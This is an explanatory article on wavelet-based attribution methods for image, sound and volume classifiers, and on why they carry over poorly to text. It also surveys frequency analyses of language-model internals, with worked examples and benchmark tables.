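With Haar wavelets, the chain rule makes the gradient for the half-sum of two neighbouring pixels equal to the sum of their gradients, and the gradient for their half-difference equal to the first pixel's gradient minus the second's. Suppose one classifier has gradients of 0.5 and 0.5 for the two pixels, and another has 0.5 and −0.5. A heatmap of absolute values is the same for both. The first classifier's wavelet scores are 1 for the half-sum and 0 for the half-difference, which shows that it responds to the pair's brightness. The second classifier's scores are 0 and 1, which shows that it responds to the pair's contrast. The signed pixel gradients contain the same information, but it is easier to see in the wavelet scores.

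Raw gradients fluctuate sharply at fine scales, so WAM comes in two steadier versions. The smoothed version applies SmoothGrad, adding random noise $\delta_i$ to each of $n$ copies of the input before the transform:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{SG}}(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\tilde z_i} f_c(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(\tilde z_i)), \qquad \tilde z_i = \mathcal{W}(x + \delta_i)$$

The integrated version applies integrated gradients to the wavelet coefficients instead of the pixels, usually with a baseline of zero. Because the wavelet transform is linear, the path passes through the same darkened images as in pixel space, and the scores add up to the same total, now divided among coefficients instead of pixels. According to the project page, smoothing brings out the important positions within each scale, while integration shows how much the scales matter relative to one another.

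The same formulas apply to recordings, images and three-dimensional scans. In a photograph of an elephant, Kasmi and colleagues found high scores on the trunk and ears at several scales, from fine skin texture to coarse edges.

### Earlier methods that masked coefficients

WAM was not the first method to explain images through wavelets. CartoonX, which Kolek and colleagues published in 2022, searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough to preserve the classifier's prediction. In 2023, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, criticised its explanations for containing blurry areas that are hard to interpret, and proposed ShearletX. One objective covers both methods:

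$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[ p_c\big(T^{-1}(m \odot T(x) + (1 - m) \odot u)\big) \Big] - \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 - \lambda_2 \|T^{-1}(m \odot T(x))\|_1$$

$T$ is the transform, $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each coefficient, $u$ is noise that replaces what the mask removes, and $p_c$ is the probability of the class. The $\lambda_1$ term favours masks that keep few coefficients. CartoonX uses wavelets and sets $\lambda_2$ to zero. ShearletX adds the $\lambda_2$ term, which penalises unneeded brightness in the explanation. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are similar but elongated and slanted, and represent edges more efficiently.

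Masks over single pixels can create false edges. In one example from Kolek and colleagues, an unconstrained pixel mask produced a barn that was not in the photograph. They prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous image, and prove a similar result for wavelets. The explanations are still unlike anything in the training data. This is deliberate, because a second network that filled the gaps realistically might restore the evidence that the mask had removed.

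The Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM) measures the effect of many random masks instead of searching for one good mask. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, divide an image's wavelet transform into a grid of 28 by 28 cells. They then estimate each cell's total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the model's score that involves the cell, alone or together with others:

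$$\hat S_{T_k} = \frac{\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big[ f(A_j) - f(C_j^{(k)}) \big]^2}{\hat V}$$

Here $A_j$ is a randomly masked image, $C_j^{(k)}$ is the same image with a different mask value in cell $k$, and $\hat V$ is the variance of the scores. The estimate includes interactions between cells, which a single gradient leaves out. But the differences are squared, so the index doesn't show whether a cell raised or lowered the class score. It also takes many model runs, $N(K+2)$ for $K$ cells, or $786N$ for this grid.

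In the fox photograph that Kasmi and Dubus's team analysed, WCAM showed that the fur mattered at the scale of 1 to 2 pixels and the ear's shape at 2 to 4 pixels. For the hind leg, only the overall shape mattered, at 4 to 8 pixels.

μ-Fidelity is the correlation between the summed scores of a random group of features and the fall in the class probability when those features are set to a baseline. On 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, WCAM had the highest μ-Fidelity on three of four networks, at 0.187 to 0.197. Adding up its scores across scales to get an ordinary map of positions reduced μ-Fidelity to between −0.037 and 0.020, so the advantage evidently depends on keeping the scales separate.

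### Insertion and deletion tests

For WAM, Kasmi and Brunetto's team mainly used two measures that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds features in order of their attribution, highest first, while the tester records the class probability at each step. The score is the area under that curve:

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x^{(k)})\, \Delta_k$$

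where $x^{(k)}$ contains only the features added by step $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the width of the step. Deletion starts from the full input and sets features to zero in the same order. A good ranking should have an insertion score near 1 and a deletion score near 0. The researchers define faithfulness as insertion minus deletion, a much narrower thing than faithfulness in general. A random ranking would score about zero on average, because its insertion and deletion curves mirror each other.

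The main comparison uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 400 environmental sounds from ESC-50 and 298 three-dimensional scans of adrenal glands from AdrenalMNIST3D. The competing methods include plain gradients ("saliency") and GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a network's inner layers. Each cell below shows insertion − deletion = faithfulness. The image column is for one network, EfficientNet.

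| Method | Images | Sounds | Volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.148 − 0.140 = 0.008 | 0.220 − 0.154 = 0.066 | 0.715 − 0.742 = −0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 − 0.113 = 0.000 | 0.267 − 0.047 = 0.220 | 0.666 − 0.743 = −0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 − 0.119 = 0.010 | 0.251 − 0.067 = 0.184 | 0.680 − 0.731 = −0.051 |
| GradCAM | 0.364 − 0.303 = 0.061 | 0.274 − 0.201 = 0.073 | 0.679 − 0.744 = −0.065 |
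| WAM, smoothed | 0.447 − 0.097 = 0.350 | 0.449 − 0.252 = 0.197 | 0.718 − 0.648 = 0.070 |
| WAM, integrated | 0.419 − 0.049 = 0.370 | 0.436 − 0.260 = 0.176 | 0.719 − 0.613 = 0.106 |

Some numbers in the paper's June 2025 version conflict with this arithmetic. For integrated gradients on sounds, it gives a faithfulness of 0.264 instead of 0.220. The main results table also appears to swap the two WAM insertion scores for images. For volumes, it lists saliency's insertion score as 0.751, which would be the best, but the detailed results give 0.715, and only that figure fits the faithfulness of −0.027 beside it. The digits were probably transposed, in which case integrated WAM has the best insertion score by a negligible 0.004.

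On images, WAM has a large lead on the faithfulness measure for all four networks tested. Smoothed WAM averaged 0.386 across the networks, GradCAM averaged 0.107, and integrated gradients averaged 0.001, no better than a random ranking. But on μ-Fidelity, with the same images and networks, integrated gradients came first with 0.228, ahead of smoothed WAM at 0.213 and integrated WAM at 0.171. Because the two measures rank the methods so differently, they can't both be a good guide to which method is more faithful.

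Part of WAM's lead may come from the test itself. Kasmi and colleagues extended insertion and deletion to wavelet coefficients, so they test WAM by adding and removing coefficients rather than pixels. In the four-pixel example, adding the two largest coefficients to an empty row gives 11, 11, 201, 201, which is nearly the whole signal. Adding two pixels might give 10, 0, 200, 0. A classifier can probably recognise a blurred photograph more easily than one with most of its pixels missing, whichever pixels those are. Integrated gradients has low, nearly identical insertion and deletion scores, which fits this explanation. A fairer comparison would also test a random ranking of wavelet coefficients.

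For sound, smoothed WAM's scores depend heavily on the choice of features. Its insertion score fell from 0.449 with wavelet coefficients of the recording to 0.169 with spectrograms, below every rival, and its faithfulness fell to 0.009. Even with wavelet coefficients, integrated gradients has a higher faithfulness score than WAM, whether one takes 0.220 or the printed 0.264. WAM's high insertion and poor deletion scores suggest that it finds coefficients that are enough for the classifier to recognise a sound, but that the remaining coefficients are often enough too. In another test, the classifier gave the same answer from the highlighted part alone for 71.8% of sounds with smoothed WAM and 51.7% with GradCAM. On a second collection, SONY-UST, WAM's faithfulness was about −0.08, compared with 0.151 for integrated gradients.

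The results for volumes also depend on the network. The table gives results for a transformer-based network, on which every competing method did worse than a random ranking would. Across two medical collections and three networks, WAM had the best faithfulness in three of the six combinations and SmoothGrad in the other three. None of these tests shows whether WAM improves on WCAM or ShearletX, because they compare it only with methods that work backwards through the network.

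### Which scales the classifiers use

WAM can also profile a whole network by adding up the importance of all the coefficients at each scale. *Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method*, another part of the project's website, compares a standard ResNet, a common image classifier, with three versions that had adversarial training, which exposes a network to images slightly altered to make it fail. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the standard network relied more on fine scales and the adversarially trained ones more on coarse scales. WCAM had shown the same pattern in 2023. Earlier studies had reached a similar conclusion by filtering frequencies out of whole images, which is reassuring because they did not use attribution scores.

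Kasmi and colleagues also searched for sparse masks over the coefficients, much as CartoonX does. They could set up to 90% of an image's coefficients to zero while the class score stayed about the same or rose. Their printed formula minimises the class score, the opposite of their stated aim, so it probably lacks a minus sign. As they pushed the mask to remove more coefficients, the background disappeared first, then the colours and finally the object's shape. For a standard ResNet, the remaining images consisted largely of textures, which matches earlier evidence that such networks rely more on texture than shape.

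A profile by scale is most useful when scales correspond to physical sizes. In an aerial photograph with 20 centimetres per pixel, the finest coefficients describe details of 20 to 40 centimetres. Kasmi and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised a solar panel in one such photograph but missed the same panel in a cleaner photograph from another source. WAM assigned importance to the finest scales of the first photograph, which contained mostly background noise. Kasmi and colleagues infer that the classifier had come to depend on this noise, but the example is only one pair of photographs. A direct test would be to add the noise to the cleaner photograph and check whether the classifier then recognises the panel.

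## Why can wavelet attribution not simply be applied to text?

Kasmi and colleagues present WAM as a single approach for images, sounds and volumes, but near the end of their paper they write, "Formally, the wavelet decomposition cannot be applied to text data." They give no reason, and refer readers to the methods surveyed by Lyu and colleagues for possible solutions. In their conference slides, Kasmi and colleagues leave text to future work and group it with point clouds (loose sets of points in space) as "non smooth or non regular" data.

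The same paper states that wavelet coefficients exist for any square-integrable function, that is, one whose square has a finite integral. Any finite list of numbers meets that condition if we read it as a step function. Whether the claim about text is true therefore depends on how we turn text into numbers. The three common ways are token indices, one-hot vectors and embeddings. Kasmi and colleagues discuss none of them, so the following analysis is a reconstruction, not their own argument.

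### Token indices

Suppose the four tokens of a short sentence have the indices 5, 900, 12 and 340. The Haar transform can be computed on this list just as it can on a row of pixels. The average of the first pair is 452.5, and no token has that index. Rounding down to 452 gives a real token, but it is no more related to tokens 5 and 900 than any other token is.

The numbering is also arbitrary. Suppose a programmer gives the same four tokens the indices 700, 701, 3 and 80, and reorders the model's table of embeddings to match. The model's outputs stay exactly the same, but every wavelet coefficient changes:

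| Numbering | Overall half-sum | Half-difference between the pairs | Half-difference in the first pair | Half-difference in the second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 900, 12, 340 | 314.25 | 138.25 | −447.5 | −164 |
| 700, 701, 3, 80 | 371 | 329.5 | −0.5 | −38.5 |

The first pair had the largest jump under the old numbering and has the smallest under the new one.

WAM also needs a gradient, and an index doesn't have one because it can't change by a tiny amount. For indices, Kasmi and colleagues are right that their method cannot work, even though one can calculate the coefficients.

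Numbers are an exception to the arbitrary order of tokens, because they have a natural order. *Convergent Evolution*, a 2026 paper, examines the embeddings of the tokens for 0 to 999. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period, shows peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 along that order. But a peak is weak evidence of what a network learned. An LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, yet simple classifiers using the LSTM's embeddings predicted the numbers' remainders no better than chance.

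### One-hot vectors

One-hot encoding avoids the arbitrary order of token numbers. It turns each position in the text into a list with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the token at that position and 0 for every other token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a six-token sentence becomes a table of 301,542 numbers, six of which are 1. Renumbering the vocabulary only changes the order of the columns.

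Each column of the table is a signal that records where one token occurs. A Haar coefficient of this signal compares the token's counts in two neighbouring stretches of text. This can be informative in a long document, where a character's name, for example, may appear throughout one chapter and be absent from the next. *Towards the quantification of the semantic information encoded in written language* (2009) uses a similar signal, with a spike at each occurrence of a word, and smooths it with a bell curve 50 words wide to get the word's local rate of occurrence. *A Scale-Space Theory for Text* (2012) smooths whole documents step by step to analyse them at several resolutions. These methods describe the text but do not explain what a model did with it.

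The difficulty begins when a coefficient is changed, as in insertion and deletion tests. If each word of "Her acting never fails to impress" is one token, the second pair is "never fails". In that pair, the signal for "never" is 1 then 0, so its half-sum and half-difference are both 0.5. Setting the half-difference to zero and inverting the transform gives 0.5 and 0.5. The third position now holds half of "never", and the fourth holds all of "fails" plus the other half of "never".

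No text has an encoding that contains half of "never". The model can still process such an encoding, because multiplying the altered one-hot list by the embedding table gives a blend of embeddings, and the gradient exists as well. But the output is a response to something nobody could type. The same is true for almost any change to the wavelet coefficients, since real texts are isolated points among all the possible tables of numbers. Image files are discrete too, usually with 256 levels of brightness, but rounding a pixel from 105.4 to 105 makes no visible difference, while rounding half of "never" either restores the whole word or removes it.

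### Embeddings along the sentence

The remaining option is to place the embeddings in order and treat each of their dimensions as a signal along the sentence. The transform then adds and subtracts the embeddings of neighbouring tokens. *WNet* (2026) uses wavelets this way inside a neural network to mix information between tokens. After $J$ levels, a sequence of $S$ tokens becomes a coarse summary of length $S/2^J$ and a set of details for each level, which together recover the input exactly. The inverse transform only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so the gradient for each coefficient also exists, and there is no formal barrier to applying wavelet attribution to embeddings.

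*Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a closely related method that uses Fourier components, and claims that it works for text and large language models. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input by gradient descent to reduce the loss. It then compares the Fourier transforms of the original and adjusted inputs, and gives high scores to the components that the adjustment preserved or strengthened.

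Liu and colleagues prefer frequencies because a single embedding value has no obvious setting that means "absent", whereas one can set a frequency's power to zero. This is less of an advantage than it seems. If $u$ is a unit vector along one feature, setting that feature to zero turns the input $x$ into

$$x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

whether $u$ is a single pixel or a wave across the whole image. The network still receives an input of the full size, and nothing guarantees that it treats the result as neutral.

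On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their method scored 6.59 on a combined deletion and insertion test with a ResNet, and the best pixel method scored 2.87. But ranking the frequencies by strength, without using the network, scored 6.34. Most of the lead over pixels therefore came from testing with frequencies, which adds to the doubt about WAM's lead on images.

Wavelet coefficients lose the meaning they have in images when they are computed from embeddings. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a large half-difference marks a notable feature, such as an edge. *Fourier Transformer* (2023) measured the frequencies of RoBERTa's word embeddings along many texts and found that, apart from several spikes at low frequencies, the power was spread almost evenly, as it is in a sequence of unrelated values. The embeddings of neighbouring words are thus often no more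 alike than those of distant words, and a large half-difference between them is ordinary. The pattern changes in deeper layers, where each vector contains information from its context.

Fixed blocks also fit language badly. The example sentence happens to divide into sensible pairs, "Her acting", "never fails" and "to impress". If the writer adds "Clearly" at the front, the pairs become "Clearly her", "acting never" and "fails to", with "impress" left over. Every pair has changed and "never fails" is split, although the meaning is almost the same. Shifting a photograph by one pixel also changes every pair, but the new pairs are still made up of similar neighbours. Longer filters don't solve this. One of the smoother wavelets that *WNet* describes spans 20 tokens, more than three times the length of the original sentence.

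Finally, a reader can't interpret the average of two embeddings. The half-sum of "never" and "fails" is a vector between the embeddings of the two words. It is much like the points on an integrated-gradients path, which Sanyal and Ren tried to move closer to real words.

Models do respond to such averages in an orderly way. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and asked Llama 3 whether the blend was red. Its answer moved smoothly from yes to no as the share of bananas grew. The model treated every blend as a fruit, and for blends near the middle it gave green as the most common colour.

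These results weaken the objection that an averaged embedding is meaningless to the model, but they don't make the average interpretable to a person. Nobody would guess from "apples" and "bananas" that their blend was a green fruit. Those are also the same kind of word, and Marro and colleagues put the blend in a single position. Removing a half-difference from the example sentence would instead put the average of "never" and "fails", which have different grammatical roles, in both positions.

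### The same total in different units

Wavelet attribution is one case of a general approach. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020) puts an inverse transform in front of the model and applies an ordinary attribution method to the combined model. The paper lists wavelets among the possible transforms.

Let $x$ be the input and $g$ the gradient of the model's score with respect to it. Let $W$ be an orthonormal transform, which means that $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix. The coefficients are $z = Wx$, and the input is $x = W^\top z$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $Wg$. The total of gradient times input over all the coefficients is then

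$$z^\top (Wg) = (Wx)^\top (Wg) = x^\top W^\top W g = x^\top g$$

which is the total over the original inputs. For a sentence, the transform works on each embedding dimension separately, and the same calculation applies to each.

Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings of 4 and 2, with gradients of 1 and −1. Multiplying each embedding by its gradient gives scores of 4 and −2, which add up to 2. The orthonormal Haar transform divides the sum and the difference of the embeddings by $\sqrt{2}$, so the coefficients are $6/\sqrt{2}$ and $2/\sqrt{2}$. The same transform changes the gradients to 0 and $2/\sqrt{2}$. The score is therefore 0 for the sum and 2 for the difference, so the total is unchanged but is now attributed entirely to the difference between the tokens.

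Integrated gradients also keeps the same total, as it did for images. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) also proves that, for the Fourier transform, computing integrated gradients directly in frequencies gives the same result as computing it over time and then converting it with a virtual inspection layer. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) introduced this layer, which is an inverse transform attached to the front of a trained network.

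The totals match for Haar wavelets as well as for smooth ones such as Daubechies, although Kasmi and colleagues write that they match only for the smooth ones. On a computer, the inverse transform multiplies the coefficients by a fixed matrix, and this operation is differentiable whatever the wavelet's shape.

Anyone who has the embeddings and their gradients can therefore calculate the wavelet scores without running the model again. The transform adds no information about the model. It divides the same total among different units, so it is only as useful as those units are to a reader. In images, an edge or a texture is often more useful than a pixel. In text, a unit might be half the difference between "never" and "fails" along one embedding dimension, which is less useful than either word.

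### Do token embeddings form a smooth space?

In the slides, "non smooth" could describe the sequence of words in a sentence, a reading that the flat spectrum supports, or it could describe the space of embeddings. If the embedding space were smooth, a small step from one word's embedding might lead to a word with a similar meaning, and an altered coefficient would be easier to interpret.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings lie on a manifold, a surface that looks flat up close. Around a given token, they counted how many other tokens lay within a radius $r$. On a smooth surface of dimension $D$, this number grows roughly as $r^D$, so its logarithm plotted against $\log r$ gives a straight line with slope $D$. They took a significant change in slope as evidence that the embeddings do not form a manifold at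 that token.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that failed the test | Share | Middle half of the estimated dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 20 to 531 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 4,096 throughout |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 9 to 220 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 2 to 235 |

Robinson and colleagues describe the rejections as frequent, but they involve only about one token in a thousand. For the remaining tokens, failing to reject the hypothesis is uninformative. If the researchers had applied their threshold of 0.001 to each token without correction, chance alone would produce a similar number of rejections, about 50 for GPT2 and Pythia6.9B and 32 for the other two models. However, they state that their reported p-values account for multiple testing. The smallest, between $5 \times 10^{-9}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$, are too small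 for chance to be a likely explanation, so at least a few of the irregularities are probably real.

The wide range of dimensions is stronger evidence against a single smooth surface, which would have the same dimension everywhere, but the estimates are rough. Llemma7B's constant estimate of 4,096 equals the length of its embeddings, so it may have reached the highest possible value. The dimensions in the table come from small neighbourhoods, and larger neighbourhoods gave much lower values. Robinson and colleagues also acknowledge that a smooth but sharply curved surface could fail their test.

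Other researchers reach a milder conclusion. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that the embeddings do lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. They found that tokens with low local dimension often belong to clusters with related meanings, unlike those with high dimension. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts the findings of Robinson's team and assumes only that a smooth surface approximates the embeddings within small neighbourhoods of related words. That would be enough for a small step near "apples", but a wavelet coefficient combines neighbouring words in a sentence, and their embeddings may be far apart.

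*Curved Inference* (2025) points out that the test examines embeddings before the model has processed any context, and that the irregularities may not persist through later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the irregularities reach the output for almost all possible transformers. With their stricter estimates of dimension, the conditions held for Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B but not for GPT2 or Llemma7B. Robinson and colleagues did not measure whether prompts with irregular tokens give less stable answers.

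This dispute does not decide whether wavelets can be applied to text. Even if all the embeddings lay on a smooth surface, that surface would probably be curved, and the average of two distant points on a curved surface usually lies off it. For example, the average of two distant places on the Earth's surface is underground.

### Blurring, black baselines and small noise

Several common operations on images depend on the same properties and fail on text for related reasons. The simplest example is blurring. Discarding an image's finest coefficients only makes it less sharp, but discarding a sentence's finest coefficients replaces both embeddings in each adjacent pair with their average. "Never fails" and "fails never" then become identical, apart from any separate position information, and a reader cannot judge what remains by looking at the result.

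WAM usually uses a baseline in which every coefficient is zero. For text, this is the same artificial baseline that integrated gradients often uses, because a linear transform turns zero coefficients into zero embeddings. Setting a single coefficient to zero produces an even stranger input. If we remove the half-sum of "never" and "fails", the first position holds half the difference between their embeddings and the second holds the negative of that vector. The corresponding operation on an image leaves an outline that a viewer can often still recognise.

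Smoothed WAM relies on added noise, and a slightly noisy photograph still shows the same fox. One can also add noise to embeddings, and the results for "apples" and "bananas" suggest that models may tolerate it, but the noisy vectors don't correspond to a slightly different sentence. The smallest change to a real sentence replaces, adds or removes a whole token, and replacing "never" with "often" reverses the review's meaning.

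Shortening a token's duration is a closer equivalent to dimming a pixel. Marro and colleagues gave each token a duration, which multiplies its contribution to self-attention and leaves its embedding unchanged. In ordinary text, every token has a duration of 1. They repeated the word "apple" four times in a sentence and asked Llama 3 how many fruits it mentioned. As they gradually shortened the four tokens, the model's preferred answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Over 200 such counting tasks, the model gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would expect if it treated tokens as indivisible. Duration could therefore provide a gradual way to remove words, although these experiments did not test it for attribution. An attribution method based on duration would still score tokens, so it would not need wavelets.

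### Less to gain from wavelets in text

Kasmi and colleagues favor wavelets over pixels because wavelets show what mattered in an image as well as where. A token already provides both, since a high score on "impress" identifies a position in the sentence and a word with a known meaning. Text therefore has less need of the extra detail.

Single tokens miss relations between words, such as the negation in "never fails". A coefficient covering both words doesn't capture this relation either, as a comparison of two models shows. The earlier model $x_1 x_2$ outputs 1 only when both "never" and "fails" are present, while in $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ each word adds 0.5 on its own. With both words present and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 in both models.

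Let $a$ be the half-sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $d$ their half-difference. The first model becomes $a^2 - d^2$ and the second becomes $a$. Integrated gradients gives the half-sum a score of 1 and the half-difference a score of 0, again in both models. The wavelet scores are therefore the same whether the two words have a joint effect or two separate ones. Removing one word reveals the difference, because the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's to 0.5. Methods that score groups of words rely on comparisons like this, and some apply a transform to the pattern of kept and removed words instead of to the sentence.

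### What a useful decomposition requires

*Wavelet as Tokenizer* (2026), which proposes wavelet-based units for images, sound and other natural signals, describes text tokenization as largely symbolic. It compares tokenization of natural signals to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding some detail. Smooth regions need only a few coarse units, which leaves more units for edges and sudden sounds. The table applies this contrast to attribution and lists what a wavelet decomposition needs to give a usable explanation.

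| Condition | Pixels | Sound samples | Token indices | Embeddings along a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transform has an exact inverse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model has a gradient for each coefficient | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Averaging two values gives a meaningful value | Yes, an intermediate brightness | Yes, an intermediate pressure | No | Partly: models can respond sensibly, but the average is not a word |
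| Neighbouring values are usually similar | Yes | Yes | No | Often not |
| People can see, hear or read the input after a small change to a coefficient | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coefficients correspond to something people recognise | Often: edges and textures | Often: sudden sounds and slow changes | No | Rarely |
| Zero is a natural baseline | Mostly: a black image | Yes: silence | No: index 0 is an ordinary vocabulary entry | No: a zero vector is not a word |

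## What do frequency methods find inside language models?

Researchers already apply cosine, Fourier and wavelet transforms to language models, mostly to their internal vectors. A transform needs values in some order, such as one dimension's values along the sentence, a token's vectors from layer to layer, the dimensions within a single vector, or the embeddings of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The frequencies are meaningful only if that order is meaningful, and even then, a pattern in the vectors may not have caused the model's output.

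### Along the sentence

Unlike word embeddings, the vectors in deeper layers need not have a flat spectrum along a text, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, decomposed such contextual vectors from BERT. They treated each of the 768 dimensions as a signal with one value $x_t$ for each of the $N$ tokens and applied the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only real numbers:

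$$c_k = \sum_{t=1}^{N} x_t \cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(2t - 1)}{2N}\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N - 1$$

Each coefficient measures how well the signal matches a cosine wave, and a higher $k$ means a faster wave. A filter sets the coefficients outside a chosen band to zero, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into one value per token. Suppose a dimension has the values 2, 6, 3 and 5 for four tokens. Keeping only $k = 0$ gives the average, 4, at every position. Removing only $k = 0$ gives −2, 2, −1 and 1, which are the fluctuations around the average.

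Tamkin and colleagues divided the coefficients into five bands for texts of 512 tokens:

| Band | Index $k$ | Intended scale | Period in the paper (tokens) | Period from the formula (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | Word | 1–2 | 2–8 |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | Clause | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| Mid | 9–33 | Sentence | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | Paragraph | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| Low | 0–1 | Document | 256 and up | 1,024 and up |

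The paper's periods appear to be too short by a factor of about four. The wave with index $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles over $N$ tokens, so its period is $2N/k$. A wave with one value per token cannot have a period shorter than two tokens. The "word" band therefore also contains patterns as long as a phrase. The order of the bands is still correct.

To see what each band contains, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a frozen model's vectors as input. The high band was the best band for predicting a word's part of speech, although the unfiltered vectors did better. The middle band was best for predicting dialogue acts, such as apologies and hedges. The low band did better than even the unfiltered vectors at predicting a document's topic.

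Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Spectral Probing*, repeated the first and last of these tests and found the same pattern. The low band raised accuracy on topic classification from 41.3% to 71.2%. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fast variation in the original vectors may hurt this task. A simpler possible reason is that the probe classifies each token separately, and the low band replaces each token's vector with something close to the document's average. The probe then has information from the whole document even when it classifies a word like "the".

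Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also replaced the fixed bands with a learned filter:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big(\sigma(\gamma) \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ has one entry per frequency, and $\sigma$ converts each entry to a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these weights together with the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. The learned filter scored 72.1% on topics and 95.9% on parts of speech, only 0.1 points above the unfiltered vectors. The researchers then tested a multilingual BERT on seven tasks in six languages, with these average accuracies:

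| Task | Unfiltered | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Grammatical relations | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Question answering | 62.9% | 67.1% |
| Sentiment | 57.4% | 64.3% |
| Topic | 27.1% | 37.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 44.1% | 56.3% |

The filters for the last four tasks favoured low frequencies, and filters for the same task overlapped by 94% to 98% between languages. For a review like "Her acting never fails to impress", this suggests that BERT spreads information about the tone over many tokens' vectors. This result doesn't show which words set the tone, and a low-pass filter makes those words harder to locate because it blends each token with its neighbours. Tamkin and colleagues left wavelets, which would preserve more information about position, to future work.

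A probe is also a new classifier, trained after the filtering. Its accuracy shows that information is available in a band, but the original network may not use that information to produce its output.

### Filters built into the model

Tamkin and colleagues also put their filters inside BERT. Their "prism layer" divides the 768 dimensions into five groups and lets a different frequency band through in each. They trained this model further on predicting masked words and compared it with a BERT that had the same extra training. The prism layer raised probe accuracy from 32.2% to 51.0% on topics and from 47.1% to 54.0% on dialogue acts, but lowered it from 95.9% to 94.4% on parts of speech. A probe on the lowest-frequency group alone reached 45.1% on topics, compared with 5.3% for the highest-frequency group. Training can evidently make a network sort information by scale, but it also changes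 the network that needed explaining.

*Wavelet GPT* (Verma, 2024) uses an idea from the Haar transform to speed up training, but it doesn't explain any output of the trained model. After each layer, its small GPT-style models leave half the dimensions unchanged and replace each value in the other half with an average over the current and preceding tokens. The averaging window ranges from 2 to 512 tokens, depending on the dimension. These averages resemble Haar half-sums, but the method leaves out the half-differences. On English text split into single characters, a ten-layer model needed 14.5 rounds of training to match the loss an ordinary one reached after 25.

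Verma points out that a cosine transform over the whole text is unsuitable for models that predict the next token, because every coefficient depends on later tokens. One can still analyse a finished text this way, but inserting the filtered vectors back into such a model would give earlier positions information about the later tokens it is supposed to predict.

### From layer to layer

Layers have a natural order because each one works on the output of the one before. Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, used wavelets to compare a word's path through the layers in literal and metaphorical sentences. They wrote 25 pairs, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". The calculation has four steps:

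1. The researchers add up the differences between the metaphorical and literal updates over all pairs and layers. The sum gives one direction in the space of vectors.
2. They measure how far the word's vector extends in that direction at the start and after each layer. A model with $L$ layers gives $L + 1$ numbers.
3. They join these numbers with straight lines and apply a continuous wavelet transform, which compares the path around each layer with wavelets at every whole-number scale from 1 to $L + 1$.
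4. At each layer they square the coefficients and divide them by their total, which gives a share $p_j$ for each scale $j$. They then compute the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Chakrabarti and colleagues call $H$ the conditional scale entropy. It is 0 when all the energy is at one scale and highest when every scale has an equal share. Doubling every update doesn't change it, so it reflects the pattern of the updates and not their overall size.

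The team tested five models with 124 million to 20 billion parameters. In each, metaphors had higher entropy over a run of neighbouring positions in the first two-thirds of the network. The difference was small. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy ranged from 2.2 to 3.1, but the average difference within the run was only 0.017. The effect size (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) peaked at about 0.34. For 200 pairs taken from real texts, it was about 0.17. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.17 means the metaphor has the higher entropy in only about 57% of pairs, so entropy is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is metaphorical.

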